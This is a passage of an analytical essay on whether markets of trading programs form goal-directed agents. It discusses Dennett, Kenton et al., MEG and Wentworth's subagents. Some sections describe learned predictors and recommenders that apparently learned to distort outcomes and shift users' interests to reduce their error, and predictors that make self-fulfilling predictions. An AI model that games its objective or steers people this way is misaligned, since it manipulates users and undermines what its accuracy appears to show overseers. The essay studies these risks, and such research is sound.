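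That result is somewhat reassuring, but it is purely theoretical. It depends on evenly matched opponents and on the convenient assumption, which the paper describes as perhaps unrealistic, that traders ignore their own effect on the price. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) presents a later model in which some of the people who can influence the outcome may not trade at all. Inside a mind or machine, one trader might be the only component that can influence the outcome, and then nothing would counteract it.

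Markets are better protected against traders who only distort prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews earlier work in which biased orders attracted informed traders, who profited by correcting the prices. Its own model concerns manipulators who change the quantity that decides the payout. Such manipulation moves wealth from ordinary traders to the manipulators and makes prices in the underlying market less informative. In an agent built from a market, the traders who lost wealth would also lose influence over what the agent believes.

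All the traders in these economic models maximise utility, so the models can't show how goals arise. But the payoff from influencing an outcome carries over to simpler traders. A trader that holds Yes contracts and happens to make Yes more likely will, on average, end up richer than a similar trader that doesn't affect the outcome, provided that influencing it costs less than it earns.

### Selection for changing the outcome

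*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection favours this behaviour in learning algorithms. In the experiment, a very simple predictor repeatedly predicted two numbers. Both varied randomly around 0, so the best prediction for each, without influencing them, was 0. But if the predictor gave a number above 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step.

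The trick increases error now but reduces later error by more. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected squared error of 1 each, or 2 in total. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number raises its error to about 1.25 but cuts the other's to 0, so the total is about 1.25.

Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to distort one prediction to make the other easier. Gradient descent adjusts a predictor in small steps to reduce its current error, and takes no account of a benefit one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Some populations then learned to distort predictions in this way, although the measure of success was still prediction error. In a simulated news service, recommenders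 trained with the added method changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it.

Replacing poor predictors with copies of good ones closely resembles selection by wealth. Selection by wealth adds up a trader's gains and losses, whereas this method compared only the predictors' errors on the last step before each replacement. But both select components partly on results that their own earlier behaviour helped to cause. The experiment is fairly good evidence that such selection can reward interference even if the scoring rule measures only accuracy. It is not evidence that selection produces agents, because Krueger and colleagues had built the opportunity to interfere into the environment, and a predictor only had to keep naming a number above 0.5 to use it, much as the fixed rule always pulls the lever.

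They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner receives the benefit of its interference. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A market designer could try something similar by settling a trader's contracts in a copy of the world that the trader had not touched, if one were available.

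### A product of selection and not a premise

If selection by wealth does fill a market with planners, premise 2 of the homunculus argument becomes true of that market, because its richest traders choose their trades for profit. This doesn't make the explanation circular, because it starts with a list of programs, a payoff rule and the arithmetic of wealth, and the planners' dominance is one of its results. Similarly, a biologist can explain how eyes spread through a population by variation and survival without assuming that the first organisms could see.

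How much this explains depends on where the planners came from. In logical induction, they are on the list of traders from the start. Selection can explain why a planner is rich, but its own code makes it a planner, and that code would work the same way outside the market. In this case the market explains which agents have influence, but another theory is needed to explain the nature of their goals. The Hayek machine comes closer to explaining where planners come from, because its programs start out random and mutate, so a complicated trader could develop through a series of simpler ones that each made money. However, the traders that Baum and Durdanovic found in their block-stacking populations were still simple formulas.

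A defender of the market theory therefore has a reply to the homunculus objection, but the reply weakens the theory's appeal. Forecasting markets were appealing largely because their parts only predict, so any goal in the whole system must come from how the designer connects the market to behaviour. That inference fails if some traders profit by changing the outcomes they predict. A test of accuracy might not reveal these traders, because a price of 0.70 is accurate once the lever-puller has raised the chance of Yes to 0.70.

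### Doubts about "purely predictive"

Whether a system only predicts depends partly on what "only predicts" means. In an online exchange with Demski, another participant proposed calling a system purely epistemic, meaning that it deals only with knowledge, if its feedback depends on whether things are true and never on whether they are good. Logical induction fits this definition because its traders gain and lose money depending on what is proved.

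Demski answered that this restricts the feedback but not what the system can learn. Any learning system that can end up using a wide enough range of programs or models might learn to behave like an agent. Feedback about truth removes bad predictors, but not good predictors that also use their predictions to steer events. He suggested a stricter definition, on which no part of the system optimises for anything except accuracy, and accuracy means fitting predictions to the world, not changing the world to fit the predictions.

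Logical induction is safer than it looks in one respect. Its traders include planners, but their bets can't change whether an arithmetical statement is true unless the statement is about the market's own prices. The risk grows when the contracts concern other things that the bets can influence, such as the behaviour of people who read the prices.

The other participant thought that a designer could avoid the problem by choosing a narrower class of models, such as a fixed network of probabilities instead of arbitrary programs. This seems right for small markets. The three constant forecasters in the Kelly example will never scheme, however rich they become. But logical induction is powerful because its list of programs is broad, and a designer who removes every program that could plan may also remove the ones that detect the hardest patterns.

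Training on a fixed record is another safeguard. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would by default treat itself as another object in the world, and would need special code to do otherwise. Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that if predictions affect the future during training, selection should favour a predictor that finds self-fulfilling predictions, whatever its designers intended. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the predictor learned only from data it couldn't affect and then stopped learning. A market that keeps taking bets on current events and paying out later doesn't meet that condition.

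Demski added a case in which neither the system nor its user has a plan. The user often asks the system to predict what he will do, and he tends to follow the prediction if he can see how. This makes his behaviour slightly more regular, so the system learns his patterns better, especially the predictions that work well as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski thinks the two together carry out an optimisation that neither is aiming at. Removing every trader that plans would not prevent this, because part of the process takes place in the user.

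## Which part of a market-built agent holds the goal

In Demski's example of a user who follows predictions about himself, the optimisation takes place partly in the system and partly in the user. Several parts of a market could share a goal in a similar way. We could find out what each part contributes by changing only that part and observing how the agent's behaviour changes.

| Candidate | What would count for it | What would count against it |
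|---|---|---|
| The traders | A trader changes its own bids or actions to keep reaching the outcome | The system's target changes while every trader's rule stays the same |
| The payoff rule | Changing which outcome pays changes what the system pursues | The system keeps pursuing the old outcome after the rule changes |
| Selection by wealth | The system stops adjusting when wealth can no longer change | The system adjusts just as well when wealth is fixed |
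| The whole market | Treating the market as one agent predicts what it does | Its choices depend on its history in ways that no single set of preferences captures |
| The designer | The designer keeps steering the system towards the outcome | The system pursues the outcome after the designer has left |

More than one candidate could be right, since a goal needs both a target and something that steers towards it.

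### Moving the reward

These tests are easy to run on paper with the small action auction between traders A, B and C. As before, A opens each episode with a bid of 5. B and C then compete, and the winner pays A. B bids 8 and leads to outcome X, while C bids 9 and leads to outcome Y. Only X has paid out so far, so C is down to 2 units and can bid no more than that. B gains 2 units an episode and holds 24 after nine episodes.

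Suppose the designer now moves the reward of 10 from X to Y.

| | A's wealth | B's wealth | C's wealth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 39 | 24 | 2 | X |
| 1 episode after | 42 | 16 | 2 | X |
| 2 episodes after | 45 | 8 | 2 | X |
| 3 episodes after | 48 | 0 | 2 | X |
| 4 episodes after | 45 | 0 | 10 | Y |
| 5 episodes after | 49 | 0 | 11 | Y |

B wins three more times, paying A 8 units and earning nothing each time. In the fourth episode B has no money left, so C wins with a bid of 2 and collects 10. From then on C can afford its usual bid of 9. The market now pursues Y, although no trader's rule has changed. C would have gone to Y in any earlier episode had it won.

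The more B has saved, the longer the market takes to respond. If X had paid for another 100 episodes before the change, B would have held 224 units, and the market would have kept going to X for 28 episodes.

The market may also fail to respond when the reward moves a second time. Suppose C has built up 20 units when the reward moves back to X. C pays 9, then 9 again, then its last 2, leaving neither B nor C with any money. Both bid 0, so the winner depends on how the auction breaks ties. If it favours C, the market keeps going to Y and never earns another reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's full design brings in new traders with starting money, and one of them could get the market earning rewards again. The supply of new traders therefore helps keep such a market goal-directed.

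### Freezing the wealth

Suppose the reward moves from X to Y as before, but the accounts are frozen, with B at 24 units and C at 2. B bids 8 and C bids 2 in every episode, so the market goes to X forever, even though the reward is now at Y.

The two runs have the same traders, starting wealth and reward, and differ only in whether wealth can change, so the market must need changes in wealth to adjust. The reward determines what the goal is. While wealth could change, the same three traders came to pursue whichever of X and Y was rewarded.

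A market-built agent's goal depends on both the reward and the changes in traders' wealth. The reward gives those changes a direction, but it has no effect unless some trader's wealth depends on it. The traders supply the actions that the reward selects among.

The frozen market goes to X because of who has the money, as an objector could point out. If the frozen accounts gave 2 units to B and 24 to C, it would go to Y. The distribution of wealth therefore records what was rewarded in the past. But the earlier rewards produced that record, and it cannot be corrected for new conditions while the accounts stay frozen.

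### Whether the frozen market acts for X

A more interesting reply is that the frozen market has kept its old goal. Someone who takes up chess for prize money may keep playing for its own sake after the prizes stop. Similarly, the frozen market might still pursue X, even though its failure to switch to Y shows that it doesn't pursue the reward.

To test this, suppose the reward stays on X but an engineer swaps two wires, so that B's action now leads to Y and C's leads to X. A system that was pursuing X should hand control to C. With the accounts open, B loses 8 units an episode for three episodes, and then C wins and the market returns to X. With the accounts frozen, B keeps winning and the market ends at Y every time. The frozen market was repeating B's action, which happened to lead to X before the swap, whereas the chess player would go to a new address if the club moved.

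The reply would succeed against some other designs. In the Hayek machine, the block-stacking market, each trader's bid depends on how many blocks its simulated moves would leave correct. If someone froze the accounts of a trained population and put a wrong block on the copy, a trader that removes blocks should still win the next auction. If the moves had different effects and the simulator reflected them, different traders should win. The frozen machine would keep working towards a correct copy, so its goal would lie in the bidding formulas and the auction that compares the bids.

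Selection by wealth would still explain how those formulas came to dominate. If the designers began paying for a different arrangement of blocks, the frozen machine would keep copying the template. So where the goal lies depends on the design. In the auction with A, B and C, the bids contain no information about the outcomes, so the market can adjust only by moving money.

### Predicting the market as an agent

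The wire test assumes a view about what it means to act for something. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, offers a standard based on prediction. He describes an intentional strategy, also known as the intentional stance, which has four steps:

1. Treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
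4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", and he holds that any such system really has beliefs. He argues that whether the strategy works is an objective matter, but that one can discern the beliefs only by adopting it.

He contrasts this with two other ways to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, as when we predict from an alarm clock's settings when it will ring. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to use the physical stance instead.

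The intentional strategy works on a surprising range of things. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and he describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. If occasional success were enough for a system to have goals, nearly everything would have them. *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University course page on Dennett's idea, mentions a further requirement, that the strategy should be the most efficient way to predict the system.

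Attributing goals to the individual traders is a poor way to predict what they do. If B wanted money, it would stop bidding 8 once X stopped paying, and if it wanted X, it would try something else after the engineer swapped the wires. B does neither, and the rule "B bids 8 if it can, and always takes the same action" predicts its behavior perfectly.

"It wants X" predicts the frozen market's behavior in every episode until the wires change, after which the prediction fails. *True Believers* does not say how wide a range of situations such predictions must cover, but *grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion of Dennett's idea, notes that we could require them to hold in new situations as well as familiar ones. The frozen market would not meet that requirement.

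The strategy works better for the market whose accounts are open. An observer who assumes that this market wants the reward can predict that it will eventually switch to Y when the reward moves and hand control to C when the wires change. The observer can't predict the three-episode delay this way, because a rational agent that knew about the change would respond at once. Someone who could see the accounts would predict the delay exactly without mentioning wants.

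So the design stance is probably more efficient for three traders, and on the strict version of the standard this market has no goal. For a market of thousands of traders whose accounts nobody can read, the intentional strategy may be the only practical one. It seems odd that a market could acquire a goal just by becoming too complicated to follow, which is a reason to seek a standard that depends less on the observer.

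### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse sets off to the left or right and ends up on that side with probability 0.75, otherwise slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by setting off to the right and 30 per cent of the time by setting off to the left. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned this will set off to the left.

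The formal definition gives every variable in a causal model a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's direction is its decision rule, and the mechanism of the cheese variable includes where the cheese tends to be. A variable *D* is a decision that serves a utility *U* if *D*'s mechanism responds to *U*'s mechanism and this response meets two conditions:

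1. It remains when the investigator cuts *U* off from everything that *U* directly affects.
2. It disappears when the investigator cuts *D* off from everything that *D* directly affects.

An agent is a connected group of such decisions and utilities.

The first condition distinguishes ends from means. The mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means. The second condition excludes variables that change for reasons unrelated to what they bring about.

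The market meets the informal definition of an agent while its accounts are open, but the frozen market does not, and neither does any single trader. The delay of three episodes does not matter, because Kenton and colleagues allow a changed mechanism to last for many trials and measure behaviour once learning has settled. They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but in general the trained policy does not, because it no longer adapts.

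This standard is stricter than the working definition of goal-directedness, which a thermostat meets. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself.

The formal definition raises a difficulty for the small auction. If the system always ended at X, whichever trader won, the second condition would require that moving the reward not change who wins. When X pays, B keeps winning. When only Y pays, B goes broke, C spends its last 2 units, and the tie-breaking rule chooses between them. If that rule favours C, moving the reward has changed the winner, even though the choice of winner doesn't affect where the system ends. Selection by wealth removes traders that lose money, whether or not a replacement could do better. Kenton and colleagues' main results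 assume that agents choose optimally and never switch without a reason, which is only roughly true of the auction.

Whether the market counts as an agent also depends on how much detail the model includes. If a modeller adds a variable for every trader's wealth and every bid, no mechanism in the model adapts to anything, because the auction always gives control to the highest bidder and the traders always bid by the same rules. The agent appears only when the modeller leaves out those variables and asks which outcome the market settles on. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent.

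That fits the discharge defence, which promised an agent at one level of description and no agents among its parts. A common design in reinforcement learning gives a different result. One component, the critic, is trained to predict rewards accurately, and another, the actor, chooses actions using the critic's feedback. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this design and one in a coarser model. The traders that Chang and colleagues trained would probably resemble the actor and critic, since each adapts its bids to its own profits.

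### Measuring the evidence for a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never explain what makes a variable a mechanism. An investigator can model the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton's method finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also want to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, so they return to Dennett's idea and measure how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

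Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The investigator first chooses a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of average utility that the system could attain, the investigator then takes the most random policy that attains it. These policies represent the same goal pursued with different amounts of skill. MEG compares the one that best predicts the system's actual choices with a uniform random guess:

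MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(D | Pa) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over the most-random policies. The sum runs over the decisions *D*, each with *n* options, and *Pa* stands for the direct causes of a decision, including whatever the system observes. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

A simpler mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess between the two directions has an average log-probability of −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would have an MEG of 0.

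Suppose that in the auction X has a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0. The frozen market always goes to X and scores 0.69. As long as X pays, the market with open accounts scores the same once it has settled. So does B alone, if going to Y counts as one of B's options. MEG doesn't distinguish among these candidates because they all do the same thing. The frozen market would also score 0.69 for the opposite goal of reaching Y, since MEG scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that an investigator could fix this by making the score negative when performance is worse than random.

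The measure can even score the frozen market as more goal-directed than the market with open accounts. In the first ten episodes after the reward moves to Y, the market with open accounts goes to X three times and to Y seven times. If we treat those episodes as ten samples of one policy, it scores only about 0.08 for Y, while the frozen market still scores 0.69 for X. The adapting market scores lower because its behaviour is less regular.

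Measuring over a wider range of conditions changes the result. If the engineer swaps the wires in half of all episodes, the frozen market reaches X half the time and its score for X falls to 0. A market that reached X in 90 per cent of episodes under both wirings would score about 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it is measured. They suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

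A high score is also weaker evidence when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested an optimal policy that had to reach a goal area in a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies could do well. A market with two possible outcomes can provide very little evidence in a single episode.

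The choice of variables matters as well. Given enough freedom in the utility function, any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. A later paper that cites this work has a more sceptical title, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). Both formal accounts depend on choices that an investigator makes, but once the investigator has chosen X as the outcome and the swapped wires as the test, it is a fact that only one of the two markets returns to X.

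### Whether the market is one agent

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that markets adjust towards rewards without having the consistent preferences that economists expect of a single agent. He imagines someone who prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain, but who won't trade either one for the other. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would swap. A committee of two that must agree on every trade would behave this way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

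Wentworth argues that a market resembles the committee because its members reject any trade that makes one of them worse off. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that depends on the market's past trades. Two markets with the same members and the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer, so in general no single utility function describes a market. *selection processes for subagents*, which builds on the essay, adds that different starting distributions can lead to very different final allocations.

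The small auction has this kind of memory. Suppose X and Y both start paying 10. If only X paid before, B has the money and the market keeps going to X. If only Y did, C has the money and the market keeps going to Y. An observer who didn't know the history couldn't tell which outcome the market prefers. But Wentworth's argument about committees doesn't apply directly, because his traders maximise utility and can veto trades, whereas B cannot veto C's action after losing the auction.

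The researcher Nate Soares replied that capable traders would take such gains. In one example from their debate, a market can accept or reject two offers. The first would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms. The second would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice 2 peppers richer and Bob no worse off. Soares said sensible people would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

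He also argued that Wentworth had described the outcomes too coarsely. A market that seems inconsistent about the total number of peppers may have consistent preferences about who gets them.

Wentworth changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits Soares with the argument that traders can sign contracts that fill in the missing preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, John vetoes the anchovy. If they already have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni.

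Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree that John will sometimes allow a change from mushroom to anchovy and David will sometimes allow a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that without this agreement they would end up with mushroom on 30 per cent of evenings, anchovy on 30 per cent and pepperoni on 40 per cent. With the right probabilities for each change, the figures might become 20, 30 and 50. They would then eat anchovy as often as before, but on 10 per cent of evenings they would have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both like less.

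Wentworth concludes that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single maximiser. He admits that the argument is not fully rigorous and might fail if the members have different beliefs about which offers will come or if bargaining breaks down.

The argument depends heavily on what the traders can do. Suppose X pays 10 and Y pays 12, with B holding 24 units and C holding 2. The market keeps going to X because C can't afford to win. If the traders could plan, A might lend C 7 units so that C could bid 9 and collect 12. Each episode would earn 2 more units, so C could compensate B for its lost profit and A and C would both still gain. A, B and C cannot arrange this because their rules contain only bids and actions. Wentworth made a similar point in the debate, and Soares agreed, that no argument would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each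 other on better terms.

Markets of traders that follow fixed rules can therefore remain dependent on their history, while a market of capable planners would tend to become more like one agent. This is awkward for a theory that explains agency by a market, because the traders most likely to form a consistent whole are the ones whose own agency needs explaining.

A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suspected that the only options are "agents all the way down" or giving up the concept of agency. The A, B and C market is an exception if an agent is something that adapts when its actions have different effects, as Kenton and colleagues propose. The market as a whole adapts in this way, but none of its traders does. However, the market isn't an agent if agency requires a single consistent set of preferences.

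### The designer

The designer who wrote the payoff rule explains why the market pursues X and not something else, but not where the goal is now. If the designer dies, or comes to prefer Y without changing the rule, the market still returns to X after someone swaps the wires. Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had worked differently. The frozen market is like the thermostat. If an engineer watches it and reopens the accounts or moves money to C whenever it stops reaching X, the engineer is part of the system that pursues X. Once the engineer leaves, nothing corrects the frozen market when it stops reaching X. With the accounts open, the market can correct itself,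 as long as some trader that leads to X still has money to bid.
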